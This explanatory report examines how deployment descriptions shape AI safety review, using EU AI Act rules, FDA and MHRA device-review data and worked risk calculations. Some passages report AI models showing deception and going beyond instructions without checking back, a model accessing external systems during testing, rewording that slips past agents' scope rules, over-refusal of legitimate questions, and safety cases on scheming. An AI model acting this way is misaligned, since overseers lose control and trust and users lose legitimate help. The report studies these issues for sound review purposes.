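# Deployment descriptions in AI safety review: what specificity makes possible and what it hides

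## What does a safety reviewer need to know about a deployment?

AI safety review examines an AI system to inform the decision to deploy, restrict or refuse it. It can happen before a public release, before a company's own staff start using a new model, or before a hospital adopts a product. The reviewer may be an employee of the developer, an outside specialist or a public authority. Much of what reviewers know about the system comes from a deployment description, a written account of what the developer is deploying, to whom, for what purpose, with what access and limits, and for how long.

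### Model, system and deployment

A model is the trained AI component alone. An AI system is one or more models plus the software, tools, data, safeguards and people that make them work in practice. A deployment makes a system available to particular users or gives it particular work, inside or outside the company that built it.

The EU's AI Act also distinguishes models from systems. Its definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, describe a "general-purpose AI model" as one that can perform a wide range of tasks and that other firms can build into their own products. An "AI system" is defined separately and turns input into outputs such as predictions or decisions. A small addition can turn a model into a system. The European Commission's guidance on AI agents counts a user interface as a system component, so a model with a chat window is already a system.

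Two products from the AI developer Anthropic show why a reviewer needs to know how a model is deployed. In June 2026, Anthropic launched the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable was open to anyone and came with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests in risky areas such as hacking and biology and hand them to a less capable model. Mythos had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted and was available only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks, though the testers did not try to evade the safeguards in those runs. Vetted defenders use the model's cybersecurity abilities to find and fix flaws in critical software, but Anthropic warned that without the safeguards, people could misuse the same abilities to cause serious damage.

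Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cybersecurity safeguards left in place. The same model would therefore have three deployments, each with its own risks, and a reviewer could not tell from the model's test score which one needed approval. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same division between Fable and Mythos, with organisations applying for Mythos through verification programmes.

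### Safety as a property of the whole system

Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". A lot hangs on the word "use". Habli, a safety researcher at the University of York, takes it to cover the algorithm in its technological, physical and social setting, and so treats safety as a property of the whole system, sensitive to context. The paper distinguishes five kinds of context:

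- other software, such as cloud services
- hardware, such as CT scanners
- the wider physical environment, such as the road infrastructure a self-driving car communicates with
- people, including how well doctors can detect bias in an AI diagnosis
- the social and political setting, for instance a health service that leans on the technology because it is short of staff

The last two are easy to leave out of a technical document, but they can matter most. A diagnostic model could have the same error rate in two hospitals and do far more damage in the one where nobody has time to check its output.

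Habli's paper argues about definitions and reports no experiment, but other writers on safety engineering reach the same conclusion. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a reason specific to generative AI: prompts, document retrieval, tool interfaces and user workflows all strongly shape a model's behaviour, so changing any of them can alter the risk even if the model stays the same. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) goes further and endorses the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's view that claims about the safety of a piece of software are meaningless without its broader context.

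A claim that a model is too weak to cause a given harm anywhere hardly depends on context, so calling all safety claims meaningless without context is probably too strong. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives the example of an argument that a system could cause no unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with substantial computing power. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, wrote in 2024 that existing models lacked the capabilities for certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, and that arguments from capability tests were therefore enough. A reviewer who has such an argument needs fairly little description of the deployment.

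As models improve, it becomes harder to argue that they are too weak to do harm. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a September 2026 announcement, the company's Astra model met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Nobody can argue that such a model is too weak to hack other systems, so the reviewer has to find out which tools and what access the deployment will give it.

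### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers use these three words more strictly than most people. A harm is the damage itself, such as an injury or a death. Habli notes that the field traditionally counted physical damage and has lately added psychological and environmental damage, while some writers on AI also include discrimination, misinformation and threats to democratic institutions. Reviewers who have not agreed which of these count will disagree about the judgments that depend on that choice.

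A hazard comes before the harm. Thomas (2013), in slides on a hazard analysis method, defines it as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss when combined with a particular set of worst-case conditions in the environment. Incident trackers define the terms a little differently. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* uses "AI incidents" for actual harms and "AI hazards" for potential dangers. Habli and the AI Act agree at least that risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity.

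Habli's example of a hazard is a vision system that misclassifies a "slow down" traffic sign in fog. Suppose the system misreads one sign in a thousand in fog and none in clear air (these numbers are invented). A fleet of cars that passes a million such signs a year will misread about 20 if 2 percent of them are in fog and about 200 if 20 percent are, even though the model is the same. The number of crashes that result also depends on other factors, such as the speed of the cars and whether a human driver is paying attention.

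A reviewer who does not know the environment cannot list all the hazards, let alone estimate their probabilities. Habli thinks this analysis is hard but feasible for AI with one specific purpose. It is harder for general-purpose AI because the relevant knowledge is split between developers and deployers. Developers often deliberately avoid specifying a purpose or context. The organisations that deploy the models may know the context very well, but they often lack the access to the model and its data needed to estimate how likely a harm is.

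### What a review decides, and who carries it out

A reviewer can support release, support it on conditions, or advise against it. OpenAI set conditions in the Astra announcement, requiring stronger safeguards because the model had reached the Critical threshold. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported a refusal later the same month, when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

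Such a decision can also arise before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment separately. The company contains models during research. In internal use, it tests their alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend) and monitors them closely. For outside customers, it adds protection against misuse at scale. The early stages can go wrong too. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing.

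Company teams do much of the reviewing. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the level and type of safeguards, company leadership approves or rejects its recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety rules, so these roles may change.

Outside evaluators differ in how much access they have to the developer, and those with little access depend almost entirely on the written description. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which four organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring in a secure environment on the company's premises. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) comes from six reviewers who had only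 limited contact with Google DeepMind. They spent about a day a week for three months on a published argument that the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. They could not tell from the text whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, memory and guardrails, which an employee could have settled by asking a colleague.

The AI Act gives public authorities a role in safety review. It provides for a "conformity assessment", the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Independent bodies can do the testing and certification, and each country has a market surveillance authority.

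No reviewer can rely on measurement alone to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Habli calls the acceptability of risk a social notion because it depends on who bears the risk and what they get in return, and wants affected people or their representatives to take part in the decision. These participants also need to know who will use the system and on whom.

### The documents and terms of a review

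A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed adopting the practice from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The older engineering definition in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) limits the claim to "a given application in a given operating environment". Few AI developers can yet produce a safety case to the standard of those industries, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases an aspiration.

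A model card is a short document about one component of a deployment, the model. It describes the model's intended uses, its performance on tests and its limits, including where it fails.

A system card describes a released AI system, including the tests the developer ran before release and the safeguards it added. The card for Fable and Mythos 5.2 has sections on cybersecurity, safeguards and the safety of the model when it acts as an agent. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the card part by part.

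A product's intended purpose is the use its provider states for it. Under the AI Act, this includes the specific context and conditions of use given in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The intended purpose determines what the provider has to prove safe. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* traces the concept to product-safety law and finds that it fits awkwardly with systems such as ChatGPT, which have no specific purpose.

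An operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which an automated system's makers intend it to work. If a car maker restricts its road-sign reader to clear weather, fog is outside the domain, and the safety claim does not cover driving in fog.

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised programme in which firms test a product with a regulator before or during market entry. Under the AI Act it runs for a limited time, on a plan that the provider and the authority agree. It can answer a question that paperwork leaves open, which is how the system behaves when people actually run it. (Engineers also use "sandbox" for an isolated computing environment, which is a different thing.)

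### Two claims about description

All of these depend on somebody having described the deployment, and two claims about such descriptions pull in different directions.

One argument for concrete descriptions is that they let reviewers assess risk. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) uses the example of RobotCorp, a company with a coding agent built on Gemini 2.5. RobotCorp's safety case covers the agent as the company has configured it. The base agent as supplied, the internet and the company's corporate functions count as environment, which RobotCorp relies on in its safety case but does not vouch for. Given this description, a reviewer can ask, for example, whether RobotCorp's security controls would catch the agent attacking systems other than the codebase. Researchers can test the argument by checking whether reviewers with fuller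 descriptions find more hazards than reviewers with thin ones.

The other claim is that too much confidence in a description hides risk. Reviewers who use RobotCorp's boundary to decide where to look are also steered away from whatever lies outside it. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that safety cases may leave out important risks. Terren (2025), in *Beyond Safe Models*, argues that AI systems often have effects that nobody foresaw at the time of the risk assessment, and cites a hiring tool that met technical standards but ranked candidates lower for having attended women's colleges. The EU's AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as intended purpose, evidently because legislators expected people to depart from what the provider wrote down.

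Terren's hiring case supports the second claim less than it seems to, because it can equally serve as an argument for more detail. The tool had inherited its bias from past hiring decisions, and the employer used it without meaningful oversight. A better description would have included both facts. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* lists two harder cases among the peculiarities of AI: users and developers discover capabilities after deployment, and suppliers update models outside the control of the system's owner. Even a careful author could not have included these discoveries and updates in a description written before release.

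## Why does a vague question stall a review, and what changes when it is made specific?

"Is this model safe to deploy?" is vague because it leaves out who will use the model, for what, and with which tools. A reviewer cannot answer yes without vouching for every possible deployment, and usually cannot answer no, since some deployments would probably be harmless. The reviewer will therefore probably ask for more information. A more specific question would be whether a coding agent with access to one repository and no internet connection could send source code outside the company during a three-month trial with 200 engineers. That may still be hard to answer, but the reviewer knows what to test and when the testing is finished.

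Medical device regulators face the same problem with software, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes figures on how often its reviewers have to ask for more information.

### The reviewer has to assume the widest use

When a developer does not say who a system is for, a careful reviewer has to allow for everyone. In *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software* (2023), the British medical device regulator, MHRA, says it will assume that the patient population for medical software is "the largest it could be" if the maker does not fully state that population or list the patients who should not use the product, unless there is evidence to the contrary. The maker then has to show that the product is safe and effective across the whole assumed population, so a company that keeps its description vague to leave its options open has more to prove.

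MHRA lists a vague intended purpose first among the four most common faults in these statements. The other three are bundling unrelated functions under one purpose, adding functions through updates until the original purpose no longer fits, and offering evidence that does not match the stated purpose. MHRA gives no counts and does not say that the order reflects frequency. Its head of software and AI, Paul Campbell, said at a conference that software devices often have a poorly defined intended purpose, according to Citeline's *What Regulators Want To See From AI And Software-Based Devices*.

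An invented example shows how much the widest-use assumption can cost. Suppose people use an AI system in three contexts.

| Context | Share of uses | Chance of harm per use | Uses per million | Expected harms per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 0.9 |
| B | 9% | 1 in 10,000 | 90,000 | 9 |
| C | 1% | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 100 |

The total is about 110 harms per million uses. A reviewer who knows the three rates but not the mix cannot work that out. Every use could be in context C, so the reviewer can guarantee only that the rate is no worse than 1 in 100, which is about 90 times the true average. A reviewer who has never heard of context C cannot guarantee even that.

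In this example, the details about context C matter most, because C accounts for 1% of the uses and 91% of the harm. If C's share of uses rose to 2% and A's fell to 89%, the average would nearly double, to about 2.1 per 10,000. Moving one percentage point from A to B instead would raise the average by only about 1%.

### Blocking a use and ruling it out on paper

If the developer blocks context C, for example by denying access to the people who would use the system that way, the remaining 990,000 uses produce about 9.9 harms, or 1 per 100,000. This is an eleventh of the earlier rate, achieved without changing the model.

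The developer could also write in the documentation that context C is out of scope, without changing the system. The reported rate would then cover only A and B, and would again be 1 per 100,000. But people in context C would keep using the system, so the real rate would still be 1.1 per 10,000. The two deployments would have the same figure in their safety documents, so a reviewer who sees an exclusion has to ask what enforces it.

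Many real blocks would be only partly effective. If a filter stops nine in ten of the uses in context C, 1,000 still get through and cause about 10 harms. The overall rate is then about 2 per 100,000, twice the rate with a complete block.

MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*, on the agency's sandbox for AI medical devices, found that devices built on large language models may operate beyond their intended purpose if they lack active guardrails (safeguards that restrict the model while it is running). A written limit on use probably helps where trained professionals read it and have to answer for ignoring it, but the developer would need data on actual use to show that the limit works.

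### No test can settle an unbounded claim

MHRA advises makers to check whether the intended purpose claims a level of performance that they could test. If they could not demonstrate it with a trial or clinical evidence, the purpose is probably unsuitable. "Safe for general use" fails this check because it does not define a set of conditions for the tester to sample from.

A bounded claim can be expensive to test too. Suppose a tester wants to show that a system causes harm in fewer than 1 in 1,000 uses in one particular context. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure would be 0.999 to the power n. The tester needs enough trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

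0.999^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.2

If 2,995 trials produce no failures, they show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials, and below 1 in a million about 3 million. These figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use.

Trials in one context are also weak evidence about another. Suppose the tester does not know about the three contexts and draws 2,995 trials from the overall mix. There is a 72% chance that they all pass, and the tester can then correctly say that the average failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. But only about 30 of the trials will have come from context C, and 30 trials without a failure rule out only rates above roughly 1 in 10. A tester who knew about context C could run 299 trials there, a tenth as many, and have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

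Each distinct context therefore needs its own trials. At the 1 in 1,000 level, three contexts take 8,985 trials and ten take 29,950. If the question names no contexts, the tester can't calculate a total and so can never say that the work is done. MHRA applies the same logic to products that bundle several functions. If a maker sells a sepsis predictor and a cardiac arrest predictor as a single triage product, the evidence has to cover both.

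A reviewer can skip much of this counting only if the model is too weak to cause the harm in any setting.

### Developers and reviewers picture different systems

Two people can interpret the same vague description differently. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case, for instance, could not tell what "AI model" covered. Developers may not notice this ambiguity because they already know which product they mean.

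The IMDRF, a forum of medical device regulators from several countries, lists what manufacturers, regulators, health workers and patients need to understand, to differing extents, about medical software: what it is, what it is for, where people will use it, how it works and how updates change it (IMDRF, 2025). Updates are easy to forget. If a developer and a reviewer agree on a description in March and a supplier then replaces the model, they may have different systems in mind by June.

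A related problem is a description that contradicts itself. FDA has counted such descriptions in submissions to its 510(k) programme, the most common route to market for medical devices in the United States. A maker must show that its new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. For the *Analysis of Premarket Review Times Under the 510(k) Program*, FDA staff examined letters from 2010 in which reviewers had asked companies for more information. In 22 of the 100 submissions in one sample, and 9 of 98 in another, the company described the device or its medical uses inconsistently. The cover letter might give one use and the label another. The reviewer cannot compare the device with an older one until the company says which version is right.

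Nobody seems to have counted how often reviewers misunderstand a consistent description. Such misunderstandings would be harder to detect, since neither side would know about them.

### Each answer can bring another request

When FDA asks a company for additional information, it stops the review clock until the company replies. In the 2010 letters, an unclear device description was one of the most common reasons for asking. The description was inadequate in 52 of the 100 submissions in the first sample and 47 of the 98 in the second. FDA explains that reviewers need to know what a device does to judge whether the company has tested it properly.

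The company's reply often leads to another letter. FDA looked at 134 submissions that had received at least two letters. In 66% of them, the company had not fully dealt with the first letter and had not justified the omission. In 63%, the reply raised a new issue, and many submissions had both problems. For example, new test results might point to a safety risk, or the company might change the use it wanted approved, which can mean that it needs different tests. The reviewer raised something that belonged in the first letter in only 4% of the submissions.

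Vagueness seems to cause most of its problems at the start of a review, though. Of the 85 second-round replies that raised new issues, FDA found that only two involved difficulty understanding the device's design or new questions about it. Incomplete answers were far more common (58 replies), followed by labelling claims that the evidence did not support (24) and test results that indicated a problem with the device (18).

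These figures call for caution because FDA's own staff did the analysis after industry had accused FDA of causing the delays by changing its demands. The staff did find some fault with FDA, judging that 8 of the 100 letters in the first sample contained inappropriate requests for data. A bigger problem is that both samples contain only submissions that had drawn a letter. FDA did not check how many of the submissions that passed without a letter also had poor descriptions, so the figures cannot show that better descriptions would have prevented the letters.

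Requests for more information have remained the norm. In 2010, 77% of 510(k) submissions drew at least one letter. Won and Lenz (2023), in *Mastering Responses to FDA 510(k) AI Letters*, cite later FDA figures of 63% to 68% in the first round of review for fiscal years 2018 to 2022. (The "AI" in their title stands for "additional information".)

### A complete form can still be vague

FDA has since tried to get more complete submissions by giving companies a structured form. From October 2023, FDA required almost all 510(k) submissions to use eSTAR, an electronic template. FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) shows what happened next:

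| Fiscal year | Failed first screening | Average review cycles | Average days to decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20.5% | 1.67 | 141 |
| 2024 | 5.4% | 1.69 | 144 |
| 2025 | 7.2% | 1.69 | 141 |

The failure rate crept up again to 8.7% in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, but it was still less than half the 2023 rate. An FDA official said most submissions were "getting in the door quicker", according to RAPS, a professional association for regulatory specialists.

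Part of the drop comes from a change in screening. FDA's *510(k) Submission Process* says that submissions made with the template get a technical screening instead of the old completeness check. The old check was sometimes stricter than intended. FDA Law Blog's *The Rise of eSTAR for Medical Device De Novo Submissions* (2023) notes that reviewers at times strayed from administrative matters into substance.

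After the first screening, companies went through as many rounds of review as before, and the average time to a decision stayed almost the same. (FDA had not yet ruled on about 3% of the 2025 submissions, which could raise that year's average slightly.) If missing paperwork had been the main cause of delay, that time should have fallen. One possible reason it did not is that companies can fill in every field of a form and still be vague. "Patients with diabetes" would pass as an entry for the intended population, but MHRA gives that phrase as an example of a description that is too broad.

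Results were a little better for De Novo requests, which cover new types of device with no equivalent on the market. FDA reports that the share failing the first screening fell from 30% in fiscal 2023 to 14% in fiscal 2024, and the average time to a decision fell from 270 to 246 days. But FDA made only 83 of these decisions in the first year and 71 in the second, too few to conclude much.

### How to put a specific question

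FDA also lets companies consult it before they submit anything. In its guidance on these consultations, FDA (2025) asks for clear, specific questions and suggests a limit of three or four substantial topics and seven to ten questions, partly because the answers can depend on one another. FDA says it may be premature to discuss performance testing if the company hasn't settled what the device is for or still expects to change the design. A company that sends a study plan without specific questions may get only general comments.

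FDA wants enough background material to answer the company's questions, but warns that extraneous information can be counterproductive. Being precise benefits the company, because FDA intends to stand by its advice as long as the later submission matches what the company described. If the company changes the intended use significantly, FDA may change its advice.

Reviewers have to be specific too. NIH's *Strategies for Communicating Effectively in Writing with CDRH* (2023) describes the four parts of an information request from FDA's device reviewers. The reviewers acknowledge what the company provided, explain why it is inadequate, request specific additional information and say why they need it. In the three-context example, a reviewer could acknowledge the failure rates for A and B and point out that the submission doesn't show what keeps people from using the system in context C. The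 reviewer would ask for tests of the block, because without a working block the real rate could be eleven times the reported one. The developer can answer that request in one reply, which would be much harder if the reviewer had asked for "more detail on safety".

A limit on questions can be too strict. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, objected that the template for these consultations turns FDA's suggested limits into fixed ones, RAPS reported. AdvaMed argued that companies with complex or novel technology might have to split one consultation into several, which would bring back the repeated exchanges that specific questions are supposed to prevent. Developers of advanced AI systems would probably face the same problem.

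### Other explanations for the delay

Missing evidence is the strongest alternative to vagueness as an explanation for stalled reviews. In FDA's first sample of 100 submissions, 52 had inadequate performance testing and 52 had an inadequate description. In the second sample, of 98, the figures were 63 and 47. Most submissions had several faults, so many must have had both. FDA also found that it nearly always based final rejections on the company's failure to provide adequate performance data, which even a perfect description would not have fixed.

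An illustrative case study in MHRA's 2023 guidance shows how a product with a clear description can still face a long delay. The product helps general practitioners (GPs) detect suspected gall bladder cancer on ultrasound. Its maker writes a suitable purpose statement, which covers adults aged 18 to 70 and excludes some groups, such as pregnant patients. But the data come from a single specialist centre, where specialist radiographers scanned patients with one type of ultrasound system. More than 80% of the patients were women, and ages ranged from 43 to 79. The maker has not tested whether GPs can use the product. It has to run a new study and limit the product to patients aged 45 to 75, and authorisation comes after a two-year delay.

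That delay happened because the evidence did not match the product's purpose, not because the purpose was vague. The purpose was clear from the start, which helped the reviewers find the mismatch. If the maker had written only that "clinicians" would use the product, the reviewers might have needed another round of questions to learn that it was for GPs.

In practice the two causes are hard to separate. A developer who has not decided what a system is for does not know what evidence to collect, so a vague purpose can lead to missing evidence, which would appear in the FDA figures as a testing problem.

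A shortage of reviewers explains less of the delay at FDA. According to its *Performance Report to Congress*, the agency decided 99% of fiscal 2024 510(k) submissions within its 90-day target, but that target counts only the days a submission is with FDA. The agency and industry missed their shared goal for total time, averaging 139 days against a goal of 124. Companies' response time made up nearly half of the total, and hiring more reviewers would not directly shorten that part.

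*Study Shows Extended FDA Clearance Time for Medical Devices*, in *In Compliance Magazine*, attributes long reviews to staff cuts at FDA, but FDA's average review time for fiscal 2025 shows no increase so far. The figures cannot rule out that understaffing affects when reviewers send letters, since a reviewer who is short of time might send one partly because it stops the clock.

Disagreement over acceptable risk can hold up a review however good the description is. Two reviewers might agree that blocking context C leaves 1 harm per 100,000 uses but disagree about whether that is low enough. The 510(k) figures are a poor test of this explanation because FDA reviewers compare each device with one already on sale, which settles much of the question of acceptable risk in advance. Reviewers of a new AI model often have no accepted standard to compare it with. A specific description at least lets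 them see that they are arguing about values, so they can stop asking the developer for more documents.

AI companies have published very little direct measurement. None of the FDA or MHRA figures covers the review of a frontier AI model, and public accounts of AI companies' reviews tend to describe single decisions, such as OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. The stated reason for that decision was the model's behaviour in tests, which a better description would not have changed. The device figures make it plausible that vague descriptions also slow down AI reviews, especially in the first round, but they do not show how much time is lost. An AI company could find out by logging every request its reviewers make, how long the answer takes, and whether the reviewer was missing a description, evidence or an agreed limit on risk.

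## What belongs in a deployment description that can be assessed?

Eleven pieces of information cover most of what a reviewer needs to know about a deployment. The table pairs each one with the risk question it helps answer.

| Field | Question for the reviewer |
|---|---|
| Purpose | What harm could the system do while working as intended? |
| Users and affected people | Who might misuse it, and who gets hurt if it makes a mistake? |
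| Access route | Who can reach the system, and can anyone cut them off? |
| Model version and instructions | Do the test results apply to this system? |
| Tools and permissions | What can it change without asking anyone? |
| Data | What could it leak, and whose text could mislead it? |
| Human decisions | Who could catch a mistake before it takes effect? |
| Safeguards | What stands between a hazard and a harm? |
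| Scale | How many times could it go wrong, and how fast? |
| Duration | When does somebody have to look again? |
| Excluded uses | What has nobody tested, and what keeps people from trying it? |

### What to write in each field

The purpose matters because a system can do harm while doing exactly what its developer wanted. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects that AI developers tend to call a system safe if it meets their intentions. In one of the paper's examples, part of a self-driving car's purpose is to move into the correct lane before a turn. Only someone who knows this could derive the separate safety requirement that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user brake, speed up or swerve at more than 2 metres per second squared.

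The people who use a system are often not the people it affects. For example, a job applicant never operates the hiring tool that ranks them. The MHRA asks makers of medical software for the users' roles and, where they matter, their qualifications and training. If a product has several kinds of user, the maker should say which are the primary ones.

The access route might be an app with a login, a public website or an API (a connection through which other companies' software sends requests). The route determines how much control the developer keeps, since a developer can suspend an account but can't recall a downloaded model.

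Test results apply to the model version that the testers used, so the description needs a version number. It also needs the instructions that the deployer gives the model before any user writes to it. Different instructions can make two products with the same model behave very differently.

For an agent, tools and permissions are probably the most important field. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a review of AI agents that help run computer networks, finds that reliability depends critically on the controls around the model, especially as agents gain the power to change things. The review recommends looking at the information and tools the agent has, the evidence and checks it needs before it acts, and how operators can stop an unsafe or uncertain action. If an agent can issue refunds, for example, the entry should also give the largest refund allowed, how often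 the agent may issue one and where the money can go.

The data field has to cover both the risk that an agent leaks a record it can read and the risk that instructions planted in such a record mislead it.

"A human is in the loop" is a common but poor entry under human decisions. Khlaaf, following a typology by legal scholars, lists nine roles that such a person might have, including correcting errors, slowing the system down and being accountable when something goes wrong. Someone who is there only to take responsibility may never catch a mistake. The description should therefore specify what the person sees, what they can stop and how much time they have.

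The reviewer needs to know where each safeguard runs. A spending limit in the payment software works regardless of what the model does, but one in the model's instructions works only if the model follows them.

The same goes for excluded uses. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download. They turned each model into 21 single-purpose agents by giving it written instructions that set out its role, what it should answer and what it must refuse. Then they asked it factual exam questions from unrelated subjects, first plainly and then reworded to look like part of the agent's job. These are the English results for three of the models:

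- Qwen-3 235B refused 99% of the plain questions but only 29% of the reworded ones.
- Llama 3.3 70B refused 70% and 4%.
- Mistral 24B refused almost all the plain questions and 76% of the reworded ones, but it also turned away 27% of the legitimate questions.

The off-topic questions were harmless, and newer models may do better. But a reviewer should ask for test results before relying on an exclusion that exists only in the instructions.

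Scale and duration are the easiest fields to fill in, but people often leave them out. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 means one mistake a month in a trial that handles a thousand requests a month, and a thousand mistakes a month in a system that handles a million. If the description includes an end date, someone has to decide whether the system should continue past it.

### MHRA's four elements

MHRA divides the intended purpose of medical software into four elements:

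- structure and function, which covers the inputs and outputs, the medical condition and what the user does with the result
- the intended population, meaning the patients
- the intended user
- the intended use environment, including the equipment and software around the product as well as the physical place

According to the NHS's *Writing the intended purpose statement for software medical devices* (2023), the intended purpose statement helps determine whether the product counts as a medical device, which risk class it falls into and what evidence the developer has to produce. If the developer changes the statement, the independent body that approved the device has to review the change.

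MHRA illustrates the level of detail with a fictional AI product for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. The maker's first statement covers "patients with diabetes", but the training data came only from people aged 40 to 70 with type 2 diabetes. MHRA then offers an improved version.

| | First statement | Improved statement |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | People with diabetes | Adults aged 40 to 70 with confirmed type 2 diabetes |
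| Task | Monitor the disease and alert users when to refer a patient | Help identify stage 1 diabetic retinopathy |
| User | Not stated | Optometrists trained on the software |
| Equipment | Not stated | One make of scanner, with operating system 2.0 or 3.0 |
| Performance | Not stated | At least 97% sensitivity and 88% specificity |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the software clears. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have stage 1 disease. At the stated minimum, the software finds 97 of them and misses 3. It also wrongly flags 108 of the other 900 (12%). If only 20 of the 1,000 have the disease, it correctly flags about 19 and wrongly flags about 118. A reviewer needs to know the population as well as the performance to judge whether the clinic can cope with the false alarms.

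The improved statement still doesn't explicitly exclude type 1 diabetes or specify the setting. MHRA's own commentary says that the maker should list type 1 diabetes as a reason not to use the product, and that use by community optometrists needs different evidence from use in a specialist hospital department.

### Operational design domains

An operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which a system should work. The concept comes from automated driving, and NIST, the American standards agency, credits it to the Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership, a research group of carmakers. Carmakers needed something like it because the industry's levels of automation describe how much of the driving a car does, but not under what conditions it can do it. For example, two cars at the same level may differ in whether they can drive themselves at night.

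ASAM, a standards body for the vehicle industry, gives two examples of a domain. A low-speed shuttle's might be set routes in a city, shared with pedestrians and cyclists, and a motorway system's might be four-lane divided motorways in dry conditions only. Testers would need scenarios with cyclists for the shuttle and with fast traffic for the motorway system.

The manufacturer defines the domain, which is a weakness if every company uses its own terms. AVSC (2020), an industry consortium for automated vehicle safety, proposed a common vocabulary for this reason. An international standard, *Road Vehicles*, sets out a hierarchy of static and dynamic operating conditions. Under that standard, a car at the highest level of automation has an unlimited domain, which would not help a reviewer decide where to look.

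*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to other autonomous systems. It points out that a humanoid robot in a retirement home may be physically the same as one in a factory, but the hazards are different. It also says developers should plan for operation outside the domain, because it is unrealistic to assume that a system will always stay inside it and there may be no practical way to hand control to a person.

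A domain can include rules as well as physical conditions. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on AI agents, gives the example of a robot that can get through a crowded hospital corridor but isn't allowed there at certain hours under hospital policy. If the robot enters the corridor during those hours, every safety guarantee that assumed it would stay in its domain lapses, even if it moves perfectly. For a customer-service agent, the equivalent might be a conversation in a language nobody has tested, and the safe response would be to pass the conversation to a member of staff.

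Khlaaf proposed in 2023 to use operational design domains for AI in general, including general-purpose models. The paper notes that aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and that nobody certifies a "generic" vehicle for every domain. Khlaaf replaces roads and weather with five categories:

- the application, such as health or finance
- the users and other people involved, including those whose data the system uses
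- the "vector", meaning the part of the system through which a hazard arises or spreads, such as training data or an interface
- protected characteristics, such as race, age or disability
- assets, such as data, money or computing power

Each category becomes a column in a table of hazards. One of Khlaaf's rows concerns a skin cancer image classifier whose training data underrepresents some groups. The application is health, the vector is training data and the protected characteristic is race. The trigger is using the classifier on non-white skin, and the effect is a higher risk of missing a cancer. Khlaaf rates this 2B, meaning "critical" severity and "probable" frequency. The developer then adds mitigations and rates the hazard again, and repeats both steps until no unacceptable risk remains.

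The columns remind reviewers of people and parts of the system they might otherwise forget, but filling them in thoroughly would be a lot of work. Khlaaf wants assessors to go through every category and subcategory and consider how they interact. For a single application, there are 8 main subcategories for people, 6 for vectors, 19 for protected characteristics and 7 for assets, which makes 6,384 combinations. Reviewers would have to choose which to examine. Khlaaf also leaves open how to estimate the likelihood of each hazard, so the frequency ratings may be little more than informed guesses.

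### Annex IV of the AI Act

The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists, in nine points, what the technical documentation for a high-risk AI system must contain. The first three points are the most useful to a safety reviewer.

The first is a general description, including the system's intended purpose, its version, how the provider supplies it (as a download or through an API, for instance), its user interface, the instructions for the deployer, and any interaction with outside hardware or software, including other AI systems.

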